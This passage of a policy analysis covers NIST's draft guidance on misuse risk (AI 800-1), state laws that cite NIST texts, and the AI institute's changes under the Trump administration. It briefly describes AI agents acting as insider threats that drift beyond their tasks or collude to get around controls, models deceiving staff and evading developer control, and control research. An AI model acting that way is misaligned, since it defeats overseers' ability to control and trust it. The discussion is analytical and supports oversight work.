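The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on technology and national security, filed its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) a day before the deadline. It objected to the new life-cycle diagram, which AISI had adapted from work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). IST thought the diagram would be little help to a company deciding when to act, because its stages overlap and need not come in order. AISI had partly met IAPS's request for a life-cycle approach, but IST proposed a different life cycle with seven stages, from collecting data to maintaining a released model.

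IST's most interesting suggestion was to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. IST pointed out that a capable AI agent, like an employee, works inside a company with authorized access. It might drift beyond its assigned task, or even work with other agents to get around controls. IST described research on this threat as underdeveloped, but the suggestion brought loss of control into a document about misuse. AISI could also have added it to its existing practices with little rewriting, because measures such as limiting access and requiring two people to approve an action could apply to software agents too.

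IST also proposed a sixth practice under Objective 6, to monitor how well a company detects and responds to misuse and to fix the gaps. This partly repeats AISI's advice to check detection systems periodically, but it usefully adds that companies should study why safeguards failed and share the lessons with others.

CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* called the new draft "a marked improvement" and made three requests:

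1. **Independent experts.** Developers should consult outside experts, including social scientists, when they write threat profiles, design tests and choose red teams. They should also let independent evaluators examine a model before release.
2. **Useful documents.** AISI should explain what each recommended document is for, and developers should consult the people who will use it.
3. **Privacy.** Companies should look for misuse without reading users' conversations indiscriminately, for example by using tools that show staff only anonymous, combined data.

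The original draft told developers to rely on independent red teams, so the first request would have restored some of what AISI had just removed. CDT's comments did not mention this. The second is close to a 2024 request from MIRI and the Center for AI Policy to specify who should see each document. The question came up again because AISI had not settled it.

### Still a draft in late 2026

NIST does not seem to have finalized, withdrawn or formally replaced NIST AI 800-1, more than 20 months after the second comment period closed. NIST's announcement of the second draft still invites comments through March 15, 2025.

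On March 2, 2026, NIST still listed the document among its current drafts. That is weak evidence that anyone was working on it, because the list includes both versions of NIST AI 800-1, even though the second superseded the first, and other drafts from as early as 2019.

NIST could still finish the guidance after the executive order ended, because AISI had also based the second draft on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that President Trump could not revoke by himself. NIST would at least have to revise the draft's references to the order, including the definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST has since worked on some of the same problems in separate documents, such as its November 2026 draft on uplift studies.

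Companies can still use the January 2025 text, and its appendices contain practical advice that is useful whatever the text's official status. But a company that says it follows NIST AI 800-1 should specify which draft it means, because only the first draft includes a recommendation to set a risk threshold for each threat.

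## How voluntary NIST texts gain force through laws, contracts and company policies

NIST cannot penalize a company for ignoring its guidance, but lawmakers can protect companies that follow it, buyers can write it into contracts, and juries can use it to judge whether a company was careful. Colorado's AI Act, which SIIA had cited as a warning in 2024, offered such legal protection, but the state repealed the act before it took effect.

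The laws below name two finished NIST texts, the AI RMF and its companion, the Generative AI Profile. None names NIST AI 800-1, the draft on misuse risk.

| State law | Role of NIST guidance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | AI RMF is part of a legal defense | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | None | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
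| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Generative AI Profile is part of a legal defense | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers explain how they use standards, but the law names no NIST text | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | The state may accept federal guidance on reporting incidents | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

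### Legal defenses in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring. A business that used such a system could have shown reasonable care by running a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

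The framework could also help a company that had already broken the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) included an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves certain facts. The company had to discover and fix the violation, and otherwise be "in compliance with" the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It could instead use another recognized framework that was at least as strict as the act. Red-teaming was one accepted way to discover a violation, and the act left the term's meaning to NIST.

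No company ever used this defense. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, though xAI's suit could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

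The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires documentation, consumer notices and a chance for human review. It doesn't mention NIST or offer a defense for following a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defenses matters less than it appears, because the duty of reasonable care is gone too and companies have less to defend themselves against.

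Texas has such a defense in force. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. Only a company relying on an internal review must also show that it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the clause the same way. A company that discovers a violation through red-teaming can therefore use the defense without following NIST guidance.

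The Texas defense is also less useful than Colorado's would have been, because most of the Texas act's prohibitions for companies require intent. They cover, for example, deliberately designing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that causes harm through carelessness often won't have violated the act, so it won't need the defense.

Because the Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change what the defense requires by revising the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. A researcher who improves the profile could therefore improve a legal benchmark. The same clause gives whoever controls NIST some influence over Texas law. The act doesn't say whether a public draft counts, but a court would probably look to the final text, since NIST can still change a draft.

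### What a Texas defendant would have to show

Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, sells a hiring tool based on its model Lark 3. A manager instructs the tool to mark down applicants over 50, and 30 people lose job opportunities before Larkfield finds the instruction in an internal review. The company removes it, but one of the applicants complains to the Texas attorney general, the only official who can bring a case under the act.

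Larkfield first gets 60 days to fix the violation. If it fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. The NIST defense matters only if Larkfield doesn't meet these conditions, for instance because the attorney general argues that deleting an instruction does nothing for people who have already lost a job. The penalty for a violation that a company can't fix is $80,000 to $200,000. If a court counted each applicant separately, Larkfield would owe between $2.4 million and $6 million.

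To use the internal review defense, Larkfield would have to establish two things:

1. **It discovered the violation through its own review.** Dated records from before the complaint would help. The act sets no deadline for the discovery, so a court might have to decide whether a review that began after the attorney general's notice counts.
2. **It substantially complied with a suitable framework.** Larkfield followed the AI RMF, which is not the document that Texas names. It would argue that the AI RMF is "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework, which should be easy because Congress ordered NIST to write it.

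Proving compliance would be harder. Larkfield could present evidence under each of the AI RMF's four functions: who was responsible for the hiring tool, its list of people the tool might harm, its tests for age bias, and its record of removing the instruction. The attorney general could reply that a company with working controls would not have let one manager change the tool unnoticed. The act doesn't define substantial compliance, and the AI RMF has no passing score, so the result might depend on which side's expert the court believed.

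Under Colorado's repealed act, the same company would also have needed to fix the violation and comply with ISO/IEC 42001. The Texas defense requires only discovery, although the separate 60-day process gives Larkfield a strong reason to fix the problem.

### Company promises that become binding

California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

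This is a duty to explain, so a developer can comply while rejecting NIST's advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". But a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). If that framework commits the developer to following a NIST draft, the commitment can therefore be legally enforceable even if NIST never finished the draft.

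If Larkfield were large enough for SB 53 to apply and promised to follow the July 2024 draft of NIST AI 800-1, it would have to set a risk threshold for each threat, as that draft recommends. If it promised only to "consider NIST guidance where appropriate", California would have almost nothing to enforce. Lawyers will usually prefer the vaguer promise. It is unclear whether any developer's published framework, or any contract, cites NIST AI 800-1. The passages on standards that SB 53 requires are the obvious place to check.

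A developer that relied on NIST AI 800-1 alone would also miss part of what California requires. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a source of catastrophic risk, and AISI wrote no practice for that problem.

California's statute also avoids a problem in AISI's second draft, where the baseline for marginal risk rises with each new model. It excludes the risk from information only if people can already get that information in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". If a rival's chatbot gives out dangerous instructions that are available nowhere else, Larkfield can't cite that to dismiss the danger from Lark 3.

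California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and describe their capability thresholds, both of which the GovAI researchers had requested from AISI with limited success. This doesn't show that comments to NIST influenced the law. The legislature credited a state working group and noted that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily.

Federal guidance could gain more direct force through incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but would violate state law if it failed to meet the document's standards. New York's new AI office will be able to approve federal guidance in a similar way, according to Davis Polk's *New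 York Join California*. NIST could write a document for this purpose, knowing that it might legally bind some companies.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

All of these provisions depend on the states keeping their power to regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to limit state AI laws. The order named Colorado's act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that the California and New York laws could also conflict with federal efforts.

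Congress could override state laws more securely than a president can. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft targeted laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably threaten California's law more than Colorado's, which mainly concerns how businesses use AI.

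Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from July, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate. Those bodies would need criteria, and NIST guidance would be a natural source. NIST texts could therefore gain a larger role even if federal preemption removed the state provisions that refer to standards.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the varied state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought a federal standard might follow. Texas may offer little resistance to preemption. In his signing statement on *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor told state agencies to protect federal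 funding if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement.

### Government purchasing

Cybersecurity offers the clearest precedent for giving NIST guidance force through contracts. NIST Special Publication 800-171 describes how organizations outside the federal government should protect sensitive government information. A standard Defense Department contract clause requires contractors that handle such information to implement it. Because companies take on this duty by accepting the contract, Congress did not need to give NIST any new powers. A company that lies about its compliance risks a fraud claim.

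An agency could write a similar clause for AI, but the AI RMF would be a poor fit. NIST's security publication contains specific requirements, such as using more than a password to log in, and an inspector can check whether a company meets them. If a contract only required a supplier to "follow the AI RMF", the agency would have little to check and would have to add its own tests and limits. Federal agencies would have the same problem with suppliers if Representative Lieu's bill became law.

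NIST AI 800-1 might be more useful to a buyer because it lists documents that a developer can produce. An agency could require a red-team report that covers the team's members, resources and results. The parties to a contract can agree to follow any document, including a draft, as long as they specify which draft they mean.

### Negligence suits

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would and someone is harmed as a result. Courts can consider industry practice and published guidance when deciding what was reasonable, but neither settles the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most owners did not supply them. An AI company could likewise follow common practice, or all of NIST's advice, and still be found negligent.

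Suppose a criminal uses Lark 3 to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Larkfield for negligence. The hospital's lawyers could cite the red-team test in the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 as evidence that experts knew of this precaution and thought it practical. Larkfield could reply that the advice was voluntary, that NIST never finalized it, and that AISI weakened it six months later. The hospital would still have to prove that better testing would have prevented the attack.

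Lawmakers can give companies stronger legal protection for following guidance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognized security framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, has a defense against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Colorado's 2024 act gave the AI RMF a more limited role. Its defense applied only when the attorney general sued, so a company could have defeated the state's claim and still faced a private lawsuit over the same system. The 2026 act expressly preserves product liability law and does not let companies use compliance with the act as a defense to other claims.

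### Paperwork or teeth

Critics usually object that these provisions reward paperwork. A company can hire consultants to write policies for all four functions of the AI RMF while its products stay as dangerous as before. A court may find it easier to check that a document exists than to judge whether it did any good. Large companies can also produce documents more cheaply than small ones.

The argument for giving companies legal protection when they follow voluntary guidance is that nothing else enforces it. A manager who wants to spend money on testing has a better case if the tests might protect the company in court. Investigators can also catch a company ignoring a risk more easily if it had to write the risk down. The Texas attorney general, for example, can demand a company's performance metrics, known limitations and a description of its safeguards.

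Which argument is stronger depends on how lawmakers write the provision. Texas and Colorado both required a company to discover the violation, as well as have policies, before it could use the defense. Colorado also required the company to fix the violation, which was sensible. But a defense matters little if companies are unlikely to break the duty it covers, and the Texas act imposes few duties that a company would break through carelessness alone. Colorado's broader duty would have given companies more reason to follow the AI RMF. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticized the 2026 rewrite for removing that duty and the requirement for risk management programs.

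### Measuring the effect

Neither side of this argument has much data. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a contractor report for NIST, economist Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. Lane proposes a method but does not test it. The report covers standards from private and international bodies, but its logic applies equally well to NIST's own guidance.

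Lane breaks the work into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. For the Generative AI Profile, the experts' time is an input, drafting is an activity, the published text is an output, adoption by companies is an outcome, and safer AI is a goal. The Texas act gives companies a reason to adopt the profile, but it doesn't show that they have done so, let alone that anyone is safer. Lane warns that counting inputs, activities and outputs is not enough to measure impact, and suggests looking for adoption in download counts, citations, surveys and companies' published documents.

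Measuring the guidance's effect on safety requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose serious AI incidents fall from 50 to 30 a year at 100 companies that adopt the AI RMF, and from 60 to 45 at 100 similar companies that don't. Incidents fell by 15 a year without the framework, so a better estimate of its effect is five incidents prevented a year, rather than the 20 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

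Even that estimate could be wrong, because companies choose whether to adopt the framework. Those that do may already have been hiring more safety staff, in which case their incidents would have fallen faster anyway. Lane recommends comparing groups that differ only because of some outside factor.

A change in the law can provide a comparison. An evaluator could compare companies that the Texas act began to cover in January 2026 with similar companies that do no business in Texas, and see which group used the Generative AI Profile more. It would be hard to find enough companies for the second group, since most AI developers sell nationwide.

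## The institute after 2025: a new mission, changing leaders and White House control

State laws that refer to NIST's texts give some power to whoever runs NIST. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the AI Safety Institute twice, rewritten its mission and gone through several directors. It didn't need Congress for any of this, because no statute created the institute.

### From AISI to CAISI

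Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's guidance, however, was voluntary. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

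Lutnick's list of functions for the center departed less from AISI's work than his language did.

| Area | AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks to test for | Capabilities that could threaten national security | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
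| Guidance | How to test models and guard against misuse | How to measure and improve the security of AI systems, plus help with industry's voluntary standards |
| Other agencies | A joint task force on national security testing | Joint testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign models | Not a main line of work | Comparing them with American models and checking them for backdoors and foreign influence |
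| Work abroad | A network of AI safety institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and seeking US "dominance" of AI standards |

The institute kept voluntary testing and its focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also mentioned agreements with evaluators, so organizations such as METR or Apollo Research could in principle sign one even though they don't sell models.

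Safety was no longer a stated goal. The word appears in Lutnick's statement only as part of the institute's old name, and CAISI's guidance was to be about security. Safety and security overlap for misuse, since keeping thieves away from a model's weights makes it both safer and more secure. They differ when a model pursues aims of its own. Larkfield, the invented company, could protect its model perfectly against hackers, and the model could still deceive the company's staff.

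The phrase "demonstrable risks" could have a similar effect. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by watching it find them. Demonstrating in advance that a model will evade its developer's control is much harder, so an official who wanted to leave that risk out could cite the phrase. But Lutnick gave his three risks only as examples, and the phrase did not permanently exclude the subject. By November 2026 NIST was writing about AI agents that take actions nobody told them to take.

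The biggest reversal was in international work. In May 2024 the Commerce Department announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes and a meeting near San Francisco. A year later the department wanted CAISI to guard American companies against foreign rules. US officials may therefore oppose a safety researcher who proposes stricter wording for an international standard.

Some supporters of the institute were relieved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His description is fair for the testing but not for the work abroad. A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would remain within NIST, which kept the center close to the staff who run NIST's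 public comment rounds.

### Tasks under the AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Officials later described it as a call to remove "onerous regulations", in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet from June 2026. But the plan also recommended a good deal of work for CAISI:

- testing advanced models for national security risks, together with their developers and other agencies;
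- testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and publishing the results where appropriate;
- holding meetings at least twice a year at which federal agencies and researchers could compare ways of evaluating AI;
- helping the defense research agency DARPA with a program on interpretability, control and robustness.

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs, and control researchers look for ways to keep a model in check even if it is working against its developer. Both fields are central to AI safety, but AISI's drafts on misuse covered neither. A safety researcher reading the plan could reasonably have concluded that the administration disliked the word "safety" more than it disliked safety research.

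The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, its best-known AI text. The White House can also ask for deletions from any other NIST draft, regardless of what commenters wanted.

### Jobs at the institute

In 2024 a prominent safety researcher joined the AISI staff who write its guidance, and the appointment caused a dispute before it was official.

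Paul Christiano, who became AISI's head of AI safety in April 2024, had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. In March, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety research, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway, and no public wave of resignations followed.

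The employees' concern about reputation was reasonable. Companies trust NIST's measurements partly because nobody thinks its scientists want a particular answer, and Christiano was well known for taking the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. But AISI needed people who knew how to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In early 2024 most of them worked either for the companies that made the models or for safety organizations, so an institute that refused to hire from either group would have had trouble doing its job.

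It is hard to tell what difference Christiano made to the guidance. AISI released its first misuse draft about three months after his appointment, and the draft has no practice for misalignment, the problem he had built his career on. Appointing an alignment researcher to a senior post was therefore not enough to get alignment into that document. He may have shaped its advice on testing, or the institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but AISI did not say who did which work.

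Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, which was alarming for an institute barely a year old. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs or left because of the threat. NIST was also short of permanent leaders. That June, it showed its advisory committee a slide of leadership changes, and seven of the eight people listed held acting posts, including the director of NIST.

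The turnover got worse in 2026. In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his departure was confirmed on July 20. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

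Fall's tenure was about as long as the 90-day comment period for NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift. A researcher who persuaded him in May would have had to persuade someone else by August. Frequent changes of director may leave more of the detail to career staff, who can protect good technical work but can't promise that the next director will publish it.

The center has few employees, so one capable safety researcher can matter a lot there, and its tests cover subjects that safety organizations know well. But a researcher who takes a job there could lose it after an election or find that a year's results cannot be published.

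### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the White House gave the most sensitive part of AI testing to other agencies. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 with a May draft he never signed. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which some in industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Without this change, NIST might have had no role in the new process.

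The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on new models. If Larkfield finished a powerful new model called Lark 4, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Larkfield could ask the government whether Lark 4 is a "covered frontier model".
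2. The agencies would measure the model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA would decide whether it was over the threshold.
3. If it was, Larkfield could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as a bank or an electricity company.
4. Larkfield and the government would choose those partners together. The partners could then use Lark 4 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals had anything similar.

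Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. The 30-day period comes before the model reaches trusted partners, and the order sets no waiting period before public release.

CAISI had already been doing something similar under its own agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The order does not cancel such agreements, and its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI could keep testing models for biological and chemical risks, with the NSA taking the lead on hacking.

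The important difference for safety researchers is that the threshold is secret. Anyone could read the definition of a dual-use foundation model in AISI's draft guidance on misuse and argue with it, as GovAI's researchers did, but nobody outside the process can do that with a classified benchmark. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some researchers may see parts of the benchmark, but only if officials choose to show them.

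Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed hacking test could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, and once the questions are public, developers may train on them and spoil the test. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies may decline to take part in the arrangement, that the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers.

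The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes two changes:

- **Outside assessors.** Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models against the classified standard. Their staff already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
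- **Public criteria.** NIST would publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The outside assessors would be independent of AI developers but not of the government, which pays for these centers. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The proposal for public criteria is more useful to safety researchers, because early access to the strongest models is valuable and a published list of qualifications would let a safety organization see whether it could ever be eligible. NIST could take comments on such a list without revealing anything about the benchmark.

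### The halt in publication

A week after President Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The Journal's sources were several unnamed people familiar with the matter. Hsiao (2026) summarized the story the next day in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

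On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, citing the September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He argued that businesses could use this work to avoid unsafe Chinese systems. The letter came before Congress's questions about the halt, which the AP dates to August.

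By November the AP was reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but this doesn't match NIST's website. The site lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. On November 24 NIST also published draft guidance on measuring uplift, which the AP could not have known about when it wrote its story.

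The halt most likely applied to test results for leading American models. Hsiao's summary refers to "leading AI models", and the AP later narrows its claim to reports about how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. This would explain the exception for the Chinese assessment. Z.ai had published the model's weights, so CAISI could test it without receiving any company's secrets, and the AI Action Plan had recommended publishing some findings about Chinese models. Guidance on how to run a test would also fall outside the halt, because it contains no results from an unreleased American system.

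Alternatively, officials may have issued a broader instruction and relaxed it after complaints like Budd's. His letter suggests that he, at least, thought the work on Chinese models was in danger. The administration has not published the instruction, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

When AISI published its 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, outside researchers could see which tasks the testers used and how well the models did, and could tell AISI if a test seemed too easy. If CAISI now publishes methods but no results for American models, those researchers lose a considerable amount of information. They can still comment on a test's design, but they won't know whether the test works on the models that matter most.

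The administration could argue that criminals would use public reports on models' hacking or biology skills to choose which model to use. That is a good reason to withhold details, and perhaps to delay a report until the developer has fixed the worst problems, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since the center could briefly report that it had tested a model and whether the model's safeguards held.

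### The unpublished testing framework

Under Executive Order 14409, the agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for testing with AI developers. The White House finalized the framework in August but kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued several agencies for information about the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered the suit, including the allegation that officials could use the framework to hide corruption. The suit does not prove this, but the allegation is hard to disprove while the process is secret. If the government can help choose which firms get early access to the strongest models, competitors will want assurance that it did not favor the president's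 friends.

The two sides reached an agreement in September about releasing documents. But around the end of October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the nonprofit that the administration would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of the things outsiders still did not know in mid-October:

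- which models the framework covers;
- who has access to the framework itself;
- whether a developer that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments.

The last of these matters because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests models and has a much larger budget. If the American framework discourages companies from sending their models to the UK institute, outsiders would have less chance of reading any government's independent test of an American system.

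Conner's title calls the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". That is stronger than the text of the order, which rules out mandatory licenses, but a company may not feel free to refuse a request from the NSA. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers will have noticed, so even a voluntary process can put a lot of pressure on them.

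The public has had no chance to comment on the testing framework, which is finished and may well affect when companies release their models. By contrast, anyone could comment on NIST AI 800-1, a draft of voluntary guidance.

### "Super intelligence"

President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on September 29. It directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in their letters, reports and policy documents. NIST updated its main AI page with the new name the next day, and CAISI became CAISSI.

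The change does not affect what the center may study. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which borrows the U.S. Code's definition of "artificial intelligence" as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. In a NIST document, "super intelligence" therefore includes spam filters. The order also exempts statutory documents, so laws that mention AI still mean the same thing.

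CAISSI's mission also stayed the same. NIST's page for the center repeats Lutnick's six functions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". However, the page no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which wrote the AI RMF, and refers only to "NIST staff".

The new term is still a nuisance for safety researchers. They generally use "superintelligence" for a system that is far better than people at nearly everything, and many of their worries are specifically about such systems. A commenter who asks NIST for special precautions for "superintelligence" now has to explain that the request does not cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. Anyone searching for federal guidance also needs to try both "superintelligence" and "AI", because agencies have used them inconsistently. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence"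 and then uses "AI" four times.

Other parts of government have refused to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to superintelligence in the usual sense. The president has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", which gives federal scientists a reason to be careful even about vocabulary.

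Five days after the order, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Giella describes a task force, apparently the same body, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has already announced guidance on AI compliance, so NIST is no longer the only federal source of such advice for companies.

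### Reporting to the White House

On November 8 the AP reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center and instead mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that President Trump had requested from his science advisers.

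Critics told the AP that the White House might politicize decisions on subjects such as bioweapons, or change or play down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a consortium member, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

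CAISI's independence was always a matter of custom, although the AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary works for the president, and President Biden also set the subjects of AISI's guidance and many of its deadlines. But he did so in a public executive order, so anyone could see that AISI was following it. With an informal arrangement, there is no public document to check. If the center dropped a finding after a phone call from the White House, outsiders would probably never learn why.

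Neither the AP nor its critics identify any finding that the White House has altered. Concern rests on the halt in publication, the secrecy of the testing framework, and the fact that the center's acting head has another full-time job. These are good grounds for suspicion, particularly because a company being tested has an obvious interest in the government staying quiet.

There is also some support for the hopeful reading. In November, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published practices for incidents involving AI agents. Companies are more likely to read advice that carries the names of two security agencies than advice from a small standards office alone. Staff who can reach the White House may also be able to pass an urgent warning to people who can act on it. But the center's prominence helps a safety researcher only if the center still listens to outsiders, and a center that takes private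 instructions has less need to listen to them. By early December, there was no sign that the new arrangement had brought in any money.

### The budget and the bills

CAISI gets $10 million a year. The AP puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the leading American companies build most of the models that both institutes want to test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may prefer one competent federal tester to many state regulators, but its request is also evidence that the industry doesn't uniformly want a weak center.

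In 2024 Congress considered bills to authorize AISI but passed none. In June 2026 House members made two new proposals, either of which would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or repurpose it.

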